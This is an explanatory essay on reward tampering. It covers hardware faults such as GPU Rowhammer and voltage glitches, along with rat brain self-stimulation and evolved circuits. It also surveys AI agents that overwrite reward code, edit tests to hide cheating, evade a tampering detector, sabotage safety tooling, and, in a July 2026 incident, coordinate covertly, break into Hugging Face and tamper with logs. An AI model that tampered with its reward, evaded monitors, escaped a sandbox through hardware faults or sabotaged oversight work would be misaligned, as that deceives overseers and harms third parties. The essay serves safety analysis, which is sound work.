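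The failures on HBM cards could also reflect weak attacks. GPUHammer found eight flips on an A6000, and a year later GPUThor found 57,247 on the same model with the same number of banks. Lin and colleagues add that server cards such as the A100 use the same class of ECC, so a triple flip would get past it there too if anyone could cause one. The newer HBM3 and GDDR7 memory has additional error correction inside the chip, which probably hides single flips but may not stop several at once.

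### Faults in voltage and timing

Rowhammer changes a number already stored in memory, but software can also disturb a number while the processor is computing it. At each tick of its clock, a processor records the results of the last step, and every signal has to arrive before the tick. At 4 gigahertz, a tick comes every 0.25 nanoseconds. If the slowest signal normally takes 0.24 nanoseconds, lowering the voltage enough to slow it by 5% delays it to 0.252 nanoseconds, and the processor records the wrong value. Speeding up the clock has the same effect.

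Many processors let software adjust their voltage and clock frequency to save power. In 2017, an attack called CLKSCREW used these settings to extract a secret key from the protected part of a phone's processor. Plundervolt, an attack disclosed in 2019, caused multiplications to give wrong results inside sealed regions of Intel processors.

Both attacks needed administrator-level control of the machine. An agent with that much control could normally write to the reward register directly, so these faults would be useful to it only if the designers had put the reward computation in a sealed region that even an administrator can't change. The faults are also hard to control, because the processor running the reward program may be running the agent as well. A drop in voltage that turns −12 into 0 could also crash the agent.

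### A machine with hands

A robot with a suitable arm could change its reward hardware directly. The simplest target is a single wire. Suppose a separate circuit board checks the floor and reports success by putting 5 volts on a line to the robot's computer. A piece of metal between that line and the power supply holds it at 5 volts, so the computer registers success at every step. The robot needs no knowledge of the program on the board, and it might even discover the trick by accident while handling loose cables. (It might also discover that most accidental shorts just destroy something.)

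Shorting the lines of a memory chip is much less promising. If the robot forced them all to 0, its reward would read as 0, which is the best score available. But the same lines carry the robot's other data, possibly including its program, so it would probably crash before it could benefit. If rewards instead ran from 0 to 1, forcing the lines to 0 would give the worst score.

Replacing a chip takes more skill. Manufacturers solder most graphics memory to the board, and DRAM loses its contents without power, so the robot couldn't store a high score on a new chip and then install it. Replacing a part that keeps its contents, such as a memory card that holds the threshold for "dirty", would work better. The robot would have to switch off the computer that scores it, and if that computer also controls the arm, the arm would stop too. A second robot could replace the part instead, or a person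 the first robot had persuaded to help.

Rewiring comes between the two in difficulty. A robot could move a plug to connect the scoring computer to a board that always reports success. This is probably the most realistic of these changes, because plugs are made to be moved by hand. However, a robot that can handle plugs can also connect a keyboard, which would give it access to the software.

### From a random flip to the right one

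An attacker can now easily flip some bit on a vulnerable card. GPUThor flipped about one per second on the A5000. But the reward is only one of the nearly 13 billion 32-bit numbers that fit in 48 gigabytes of memory. Even with GPUThor, only about one bit in 75,000 on the A6000 can flip, so a reward's top exponent bit will almost never be flippable. To turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38, that bit also has to flip from 0 to 1, so its cell must be one that stores 0 as charge.

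Time is also an obstacle, because writing a new reward restores the charge in its cells, so a flip has to happen between one write and the next. On the A6000, 12,300 openings take about 4 milliseconds at GPUThor's fastest rate. A robot that scores itself ten times a second leaves enough time for that, but a number in frequent use usually sits in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that doesn't store bits in leaky capacitors. A training program that collects thousands of rewards before each update is a better target, because the rewards may stay in DRAM for minutes.

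An attack on the page tables doesn't require finding the reward, but it has other conditions. A table has to be next to rows that the program can hammer, and one of its entries has to lie on a weak cell. The flip has to change one of the entry's address bits, which make up 25 of the 128 bits in the entries that GPUThor targets. The new address then has to lead to memory the program controls, but a random flip is more likely to lead to an invalid page or somebody else's data. Finally, another table has to be at that address. To meet these conditions, Lin, Yan and colleagues first had to work out how NVIDIA's undocumented software places its tables.

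As with the laser and the microphone, a trial-and-error learner would have no partial success to build on. The cleaning robot probably wouldn't begin, because its policy outputs motor commands and can't control which memory rows its computer opens. The realistic candidate for this attack is a language-model agent that writes and runs its own GPU programs. It wouldn't have to rediscover the method, because the GPUBreach code is already public.

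### Why software is usually cheaper

An agent like that would normally have easier options. If a test script computes its reward, the agent can edit the script in seconds. If the script is off limits, the agent can look for a permission set incorrectly, a leaked password or a bug in its sandbox. These attempts may fail, but failing to open a file doesn't crash the card, and the agent can try another file straight away.

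| | Software route | Memory fault |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | a writable file, a wrong permission or a bug | a program on the same vulnerable chip as the target |
| Preparation | from seconds to a long search | about a minute with ECC off, about four days with ECC on |
| Cost of a mistake | usually an error message | wrong data, or a crash of the whole card |
| Trace left behind | file changes and access logs | with ECC on, error counts and resets (a triple flip counts as a corrected error) |
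| How designers fix it | often with a software update | new hardware, or stricter separation of programs |

The preparation times for memory faults come from Lin and colleagues' results on the A6000, and they assume that someone has already developed the attack. With the GPUHammer pattern, the same takeover with ECC off took almost 22 hours. The effort required is therefore a weaker objection to hardware attacks than it was in 2025, though it still holds wherever an attacker could achieve the same result by editing a writable file.

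An agent would have the most reason to use a hardware fault if the designers had closed every software route. Rowhammer breaks the separation between programs that software security depends on, and no update can fully remove it. An agent could therefore still escape a well-built sandbox if it shared a vulnerable card with the program that scores it. Running the agent and the scoring program on separate machines would prevent this.

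There is no public record of an AI agent using Rowhammer, a voltage fault or any other hardware fault to raise its reward. People designed and ran all of the attacks described here, and none targeted a reward register. Agents have escaped their sandboxes, including OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in August. However, The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that neither escape needed a hardware flaw.

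## Physical shortcuts taken by rats and by evolved circuits

Older experiments on rats and electronic circuits provide some evidence of physical shortcuts. In the 1950s, rats learned to stimulate the reward systems in their own brains. In the 1990s, programs that designed circuits by trial and error began to produce circuits that depended on physical effects no circuit diagram would show.

### A pedal wired to the brain

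James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, discovered the effect while sending brief electrical pulses to a rat's brain as the rat explored an open enclosure. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last pulse.

Olds and a graduate student, Peter Milner, then let rats control the current themselves. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported on 15 rats with electrodes at various sites. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, on each of two days a rat spent three hours in a box where pressing a lever sent current to its brain, then half an hour with the current off. Its score was the share of 30-second periods in which it pressed at least once. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, a region in the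 middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. They scored 75% to 92% with the current on and less than 22% with it off. At some other sites the rats avoided the lever, and at many the current made no difference.

These percentages don't show how fast the rats pressed, because a 30-second period with one press counts the same as one with fifty. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives hourly counts from later experiments with a pedal.

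| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Any site, current off (after the first hour) | about 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

The highest rate was almost two presses per second. Each press gave at most half a second of current, so the rat had to let go of the pedal and press again for more.

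To test whether the small box was making the rats press compulsively, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. On their first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, the rats took more than 100 seconds on day one but only 12 seconds on day four. They had learned where the stimulation was and ran straight to it.

### When rats gave up food

Rats also put up with pain to get the current. In one of Olds's experiments, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to reach another. Well-fed rats tolerated much stronger foot shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated for a meal.

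The best-known result, that rats will starve for the stimulation, depends on the conditions. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965), Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day to press for food or for stimulation. The rats had no other chance to eat, and some with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour on stimulation and starved. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had found in 1964 that rats with constant access to both food and stimulation kept up their weight for weeks. A rat that presses thousands of times an hour has little time to eat during a one-hour session, but has enough time for both over a full day.

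The electrode's position also affected whether a rat reached something like satiation. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went back to pressing at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times a day, whether it had access to the lever for one hour or all 24.

There are similar reports about people. In 1986, the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she used it all day, neglecting her hygiene and family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to try to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but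 she always demanded it back.

Her case is a problem for part of Turner's argument. His trash robot leaves its reward button alone because it foresees that pressing the button would change what it wants. The woman could see what the stimulator was doing to her and still couldn't leave it alone, so such foresight may protect an agent much better before it has tried the signal than afterward. But this is only one case, and she was also in pain.

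### Wanting and liking

An animal's pressing rate shows only how strongly it is drawn to the stimulation, though early accounts often described the stimulated sites as pleasure centers. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call this pull "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward.

Researchers can measure liking in rats from their faces, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein made rats eat more by stimulating the hypothalamus. The rats showed no more signs of enjoying a sweet taste, so the stimulation had apparently increased their wanting without increasing their liking. Olds had already found that the electrodes that seemed to make rats hungrier usually also produced extremely high pressing rates, which fits this account because such rates would be odd if the rats were pressing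 only to feel satisfied.

In *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) traced part of the mechanism in monkeys. They found neurons that responded to the sight or taste of food when a monkey was hungry but not when it was full. The monkeys would also work for electrical stimulation of the same region, but worked less for it after eating. At such sites, the current seems to activate neurons that food would normally activate through the eyes and tongue. The nearest equivalent in the cleaning robot is a false signal that enters the reward process at a point after the camera.

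The distinction makes the rats more relevant to machines. Self-stimulation seems to require only a signal that makes the animal repeat whatever produced it, and rewards in reinforcement learning are designed to have that effect. If self-stimulation depended on pleasure, we might learn nothing from it about a program that feels none.

### Who built the route

The rats had only the last step to discover, because the experimenters had drilled the hole, inserted the electrode and wired it to the pedal. That step was hard to miss, since a rat that looked out of the only opening in Olds's box would step on the pedal. This happened about 25 times in the first hour even with the current off. At the best electrode sites, the rats learned to press within a minute or two.

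The objection is correct. The rat experiments show that an animal will use a route into its reward system that is already open, sometimes until it dies, but not that it would look for a route or make one. The woman with the stimulator went slightly further by trying to get more from the device than its settings allowed, but surgeons had given her the device too.

However, people can build such a route without meaning to. *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, recounts that the first rewarding electrode was misplaced by accident. A machine's reward register is also more exposed than a rat's hypothalamus, which the skull protects, because the scoring program needs a working connection to write to the register. If an engineer mistakenly gives the agent access to that connection, the agent can set its own reward, much as Olds's surgery let a rat stimulate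 its own brain.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The rat experiments leave open whether trial and error can discover a physical route that nobody built, and evolved circuits provide some evidence on this. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose components and connections software can rearrange. He wanted a circuit that would output 5 volts for one of two tones (1,000 Hz and 10,000 Hz) and 0 volts for the other.

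This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none. The circuit had only 100 of the chip's cells. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, but even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to complete a cycle.

He used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection. A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, and the search started with 50 random strings. In each generation, the program loaded every circuit onto the real chip and scored it. It copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. The best circuit was likely to have twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. The program often spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

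To score a circuit, the program played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. If S₁ is the total of the five readings for the low tone and S₁₀ the total for the high tone, then

fitness = |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that correct for small errors in the integrator. A circuit therefore scored well if its average output was very different for the two tones.

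None of the first 50 circuits could distinguish the tones. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations. Testing 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each would take about 14 days in total, and the whole run lasted two to three weeks.

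Thompson then worked out which cells mattered. A program picked a cell at random, held its output constant and tested the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program restored the cell. Otherwise it left the cell's output constant and tried another. This left 32 cells whose outputs could not be held constant without reducing performance. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Holding one of these constant badly reduced performance, even though its own output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells might be affecting their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

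The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10 °C range of temperatures that had occurred during the run, but began to make errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Thompson's circuit did the task he set, so it was neither gaming nor tampering. It is still good evidence that a search can use physical effects its designer didn't know were available.

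### An oscillator that was a radio

In a later experiment, the search found a way to avoid the task. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25,000 Hz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect the transistors in any combination by setting about 1,500 switches, and he used a genetic algorithm to choose the settings.

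A converter measured the frequency of each circuit's output 20 times over 2 milliseconds. For outputs above 60 Hz, the score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average strength of the signal, f its average frequency, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The ratio rewards a steady frequency and the last bracket rewards being near the target. A signal that averaged 25,000 Hz but wandered between 24,000 and 26,000 would still get 92% of the maximum for frequency.

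Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. Their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which happened to stay steady enough during the 2-millisecond test.

The researchers found further evidence by putting a hand near the circuits. In many that didn't oscillate, this made the output voltage rise and stay high until the person touched something grounded. This showed that the circuits were extremely sensitive to electric fields, as a radio receiver has to be. The metal tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and an open switch, which should have passed no signal, provided the sensitive input.

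Two features of the fitness measure helped produce this result. The first is the term a, which rewarded any strong signal, even noise. Layzell had added it because his early attempts, which rewarded only oscillation, failed. The second is the 60 Hz limit, which the researchers chose so that a circuit couldn't score by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. The limit excluded that hum but not the outside signal that the circuits picked up.

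### Paths missing from the diagram

A simulation would have excluded both results. In a standard simulation of Thompson's chip, cells affect each other only through the connections in the design, so fixing the output of an unconnected cell changes nothing. A simulation of Layzell's board would contain no nearby computers unless someone had added them. Bird, Layzell and colleagues point out in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* that designers have to specify every interaction between a simulated device and its surroundings, and that they include only those they consider relevant to keep the computation manageable.

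A physical test automatically includes every interaction that affects the circuit. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the power supply was heavily filtered. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the NASA engineer Jason Lohn described experiments in which researchers had accidentally powered evolving circuits through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often ruined many of the best circuits.

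Adding physics to a simulation helps only if someone knows what to add. Bird and Layzell simulated their oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, but the simulations didn't oscillate. Researchers later simulated Thompson's circuit and also rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither copy worked. But when Layzell found that some circuits needed an attached oscilloscope, he added a resistor to a simulation to represent it, and the simulated circuit worked.

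This is a reason to doubt any safety argument that relies on a diagram. If the cleaning robot's designers check its wiring and find no line from the motor controller to the reward register, they have shown only that the robot can't reach the register by the routes they drew. It might still reach it through shared power lines, heat, radio waves or sound, and Rowhammer is a known case inside memory chips. But most stray effects are far too weak or too random to change a stored number in a useful way, so a usable path may not exist even though the diagram can't rule one out.

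### A quarter of a million trials

A genetic algorithm makes random changes and keeps what scores well, without planning, so these circuits can't show that an agent would think of a physical shortcut. They also can't show that a large system would stumble on one, because the circuits were tiny and the number of trials was huge. Thompson's search tested about 250,000 circuits. A robot that needed ten minutes per trial would take almost five years to run that many.

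A fleet of 1,000 robots could get through them in two days, but they would be less likely to learn a shortcut that works on only one machine. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in a typical oscillator with others of the same type, its frequency changed by up to 30%. Thompson proposed to exploit such variation by testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, hoping to evolve circuits that worked on all of them. Training on varied hardware should likewise remove shortcuts that depend on one chip's quirks. It would not stop robots from learning to cover their cameras, because that shortcut works on every robot.

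The search also needed partial success to build on. Thompson's earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. This supports the idea that a blind learner could learn to add false steps to a step counter but not to send a spoken command by laser.

Shortcuts are harder to find by blind search, but they are also harder for people to notice. The evolved circuits had no intention that anyone could have detected beforehand, so the only way to discover the radio was to examine what the circuit did. A system that understands physics could need far fewer trials than a genetic algorithm, but it would probably still have to experiment, since expert engineers couldn't predict these effects.

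### What happened to the measurement

The evolved radio output a real signal of roughly the right frequency, and the converter that measured it registered it correctly. The radio did not interfere with the converter. The designers wanted the circuit to generate the signal itself, but their formula didn't require this. By the definitions used here, the radio is an example of specification gaming, not tampering.

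One of Layzell's earlier circuits did use an instrument. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, evolved a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and the reverse. After about 2,000 generations, the search produced a nearly perfect gate that did not use the 0-volt line he had provided. Its current returned through the oscilloscope he was using to observe it, and the gate stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. The oscilloscope had become part of the circuit, but it gave no false measurements, and the score came from a separate converter whose readings were accurate.

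The closest case to tampering comes from Thompson's scoring. A circuit that connects its input directly to its output has the same average voltage for both tones, so it should score zero. But Thompson's integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones, and his correction constants imply that the reading for the low tone was about 0.7% higher. Without the correction, this error gave useless circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. The circuits benefited from the error but did not cause it. Tampering would require a circuit that produced such an error, for example by sending interference into the integrator.

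None of these experiments is known to have produced a circuit that did that, although Thompson's setup may have allowed it. The chip and the integrator were on the same card, and any interference that separated the two readings would have raised the score. Thompson could rule this out for his final circuit because he also had an oscilloscope on the chip's output, which showed the voltage switching cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. He couldn't have told from the score alone whether the circuit was distinguishing the tones or disturbing the integrator.

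## What trained AI agents have done to their own measurements

Trained agents have falsified the readings used to score them, first in simulations and more recently in real software, though none of the evolved circuits is known to have done so. The closest case involving a physical robot is an arm that learned to satisfy a faulty judge without tampering with its camera.

### A simulated hand

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's judgments instead of a hand-written reward. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behavior and chose the better one. A program learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the program's predictions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that should have grasped an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it seemed from that viewpoint to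 be holding the object.

This is input tampering, though a borderline case. A hand has to move near the object to do its job, so the designers must have accepted that it would sometimes block the view. But once the hand was in that position, the picture looked the same whether or not it was holding anything, which was the only fact that mattered. The repair also fits this label, because it improved the picture and left the judging process as it was. The team added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

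OpenAI published an animation of the trick but no count of how often it happened. The hand's early movements were random, so some of them probably lined it up with the object in the camera's view by chance. People would have preferred those clips, and training would have strengthened the movement. The hand didn't need any concept of a camera or a judge to learn the trick this way.

One agent found a rough counterpart of the delusion box in a video game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about unexpected behavior, describes how it sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. In NetHack, the dungeon game the paper discusses, a hallucinating character sees creatures with the wrong appearance, so an agent rewarded for what appears on its screen can see its target where there isn't one. This is also input tampering, but the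 agent changed its own view rather than a judge's.

### Blocks that hold the reward

In REALab, a simulator by Kumar and colleagues, the distance between two blocks stores the reward, and the agent can push the blocks. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020) measured how often trained agents pushed them.

In the main task, a room contains small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Most agents trained for eight hours, or about 100 million steps, but the standard reward learner trained for 24 hours. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading from the blocks ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

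| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner, penalized by a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learners that maximize approval one step at a time (two algorithms) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Learner with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard learner ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, which it carried to new places. This is reward function tampering, since the blocks are the reward register, and it made the agent's observed rewards roughly 300 times as large as usual. The agent in the last row is a baseline. It got its reward through a channel it couldn't affect, so it had no reason to touch the blocks, and its 6% presumably came from bumping into them.

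The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labeled examples. It subtracted points for suspected tampering and ended the episode if its estimated probability of tampering was above 50%. It caught every episode in which a standard agent that hadn't trained against it tampered. An agent that did train against it eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each one a little at a time. That agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

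The agents in the third row learned from a simulated supervisor that scored the overall merit of each action, and they tried to maximize only the next score. They mostly gathered apples as intended, but if their route took them right past a block, they picked it up or threw it. They took opportunities to tamper but did not create them, as the earlier argument about short horizons predicts. A variant called decoupled approval reduced the rates to 6% and 12%. Kumar and colleagues also describe an agent that ignored the blocks after learning by imitating a demonstrator.

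These results show that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can find and use a reward register within its reach. However, the blocks are an unusually easy target. They are large and visible, stand in the same room as the apples, and even a small push immediately changes the reward.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a harder version. A simulated robot arm has to reach a target, but it can also tamper with its reward by staying in one region for several frames, as if holding down a button. Random movements almost never do this. The arm typically discovered the tampering only when the target happened to lie inside the region, so doing the task properly kept it there. After that, it consistently learned to tamper. Kumar and colleagues had similarly argued that accidental tampering is most likely when the task requires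 an agent to handle the objects that carry its feedback.

The same study includes a simulated sensor fault, modeled on motion sensor failures in legged robots. If the robot is moving fast enough and the contact forces on its body exceed a threshold of 400, it receives a false bonus of ten times the force. Exploiting the fault would be input tampering through the transducer, which makes this the closest of these simulations to the physical tricks that work on accelerometers. But the researchers wrote the fault into the simulator, and a hard knock to a real sensor may be more likely to produce a useless reading than one that increases the reward.

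### An arm that opened the wrong drawer

Engineers increasingly train robots with a learned judge, a neural network that uses camera images to score how well the robot is following an instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) reports using such a judge to train real robots. Training with it worked better than training with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 model and came closer to the results of training with rewards from people. A robot trained this way is in much the same position as the cleaning robot, because its reward depends on camera images.

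In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot trains against such a judge. They used a judge called Robometer to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. They then ran the trained policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm without further training.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, and opened the wrong drawer |
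|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 13 of 120 trials | 10 of 120 |
| Robometer | 21 of 120 | 29 of 120 |
| The simulator's record of whether the task was complete | 24 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Robometer, with unrelated objects put back | 22 of 120 | 13 of 120 |

Training with Robometer made the arm succeed more often, but it also nearly tripled the number of failures involving the wrong drawer. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem. Robometer had also seemed accurate before the training. Among the starting policy's attempts, it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. That figure fell to 54%, barely above chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

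Most failures accomplish nothing and score low, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. Luo and colleagues model training as a reweighting, in which the new share of each outcome is proportional to

old share × e^(r/β),

where r is the judge's score and β sets how closely the policy has to stay to its starting point. In the simulation, the arm began with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong drawers. Suppose the judge scores both outcomes equally, and high enough to make each of them 2.2 times as common relative to the other failures. The shares then become 28% and 23%. The measured results were 27% and 25%.

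This is specification gaming by the definitions used here, because the camera showed the drawers accurately and the judge, which nobody had altered, was wrong about them. The repair in the last row redraws each image with the objects that the instruction doesn't mention back in their original places, so the judge can't reward the arm for moving them.

The real arm still opened the wrong drawers, even though it was no longer learning or receiving reward. This supports the earlier point that a shipped robot keeps the tricks it learned in training.

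There seems to be no published case of a physical robot that learned to cover, damage or deceive its own camera. This is only weak evidence that robots wouldn't do it, because few have had the chance. Many robots learn in simulation, and Kumar and colleagues note that engineers often keep a real robot physically apart from the machines that calculate its reward. Few people have looked for such behavior, either. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for judging robots and calls the question of how far a robot can exploit a learned judge "largely undeveloped".

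Engineers have nevertheless expected this kind of tampering for years. *SERL* (2024), a set of software tools for training robots, guards against a robot finding images that its success detector wrongly accepts. The software adds everything the robot does to the detector's examples of failure and retrains the detector after each round.

### Language models that can edit their tests

A language-model agent often runs on the same computer as the program that scores it, so it can tamper with its score without a physical body. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether minor cheating would lead to more serious cheating. They trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could get extra reward by, for example, flattering a user's political views or altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that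 computed its reward.

The model overwrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also changed the tests to avoid detection. A model without the earlier training never did it in 100,000 trials; at the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times. This is clear reward function tampering, and nobody had trained the model to do it. But it was rare, and it happened in what *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) calls "constructed conditions", with the reward code placed where the model could reach it.

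Reinforcement learning can make the behavior much more common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarizes a study by Khalifa in which models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. Two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Another six models first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of those six started to cheat within 100 training steps, and their real performance collapsed. Cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts. Some models tried to cheat, failed, went back to honest work and later succeeded at cheating, most readily when honest work earned little reward. A period of honest work during training therefore doesn't rule out later cheating.

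Most of the models in that study cheated little or not at all, which suggests that training does not always teach a model to cheat when it can. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found large differences between models, with exploit rates ranging from 0% to 13.9% across 13 leading models. Its tasks let an agent skip checks, infer answers from stray information or tamper with the functions that evaluate it, and the rates combine all of these shortcuts.

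Training a model to cheat can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to make its tests report success without checking the program, which is reward function tampering. It also began to fake good behavior and sabotage code. When the researchers asked it to help with their safety project, which included a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the work about 12% of the time.

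That sabotage raised no reward, so it was neither input tampering nor reward function tampering. It still matters because when a designer discovers tampering in training, the tools meant to catch it may also have been sabotaged.

The spread to other behavior seems to depend partly on what the model takes cheating to mean. MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that still became misaligned when it learned to cheat, even though it had been trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior.

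The coding problems in *Shallow Beliefs* had deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. A model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the answers the tests would accept. Ending the program early is reward function tampering, because it prevents the scoring. Returning the accepted answers is specification gaming, because the tests still run as written. Many studies report a single rate for both.

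### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The largest known incident took place while OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

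The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

The incident therefore includes several kinds of behavior. Breaking into another company's computers to learn about a scorer can be preparation for tampering, but it is not itself either form of tampering. Giving the scorer false evidence of success is input tampering, because the scorer still works as written. A later event comes closer to reward function tampering. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026), on July 19 five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers,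 changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

About 7% of the agents' transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Investigators have to rely heavily on such transcripts to learn why an agent acted, so any conclusion about motive is somewhat less certain.

### How often the newest models cheat

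In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that the seven models with the lowest rates were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

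Gray Swan counts more than tampering as cheating. It also counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is harmful but doesn't falsify a measurement. The cheating rates are therefore only upper limits on tampering in these scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra tampered at most 0.8% of the time, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a cheating rate of 62.8%, could have tampered often or rarely.

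The comparison is also mostly between companies, so it can't show that models in general are improving. A low rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to unusual ones. The July agents faced hard problems and had days to work on them together, conditions that 25 short scenarios may not reproduce.

The best available data from outside laboratories are complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehavior by AI agents. An automated classifier labeled 87 of them as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many tasks went well. But they suggest that the behavior also occurs in everyday use, where no training algorithm is using the score.

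### What the agents were after

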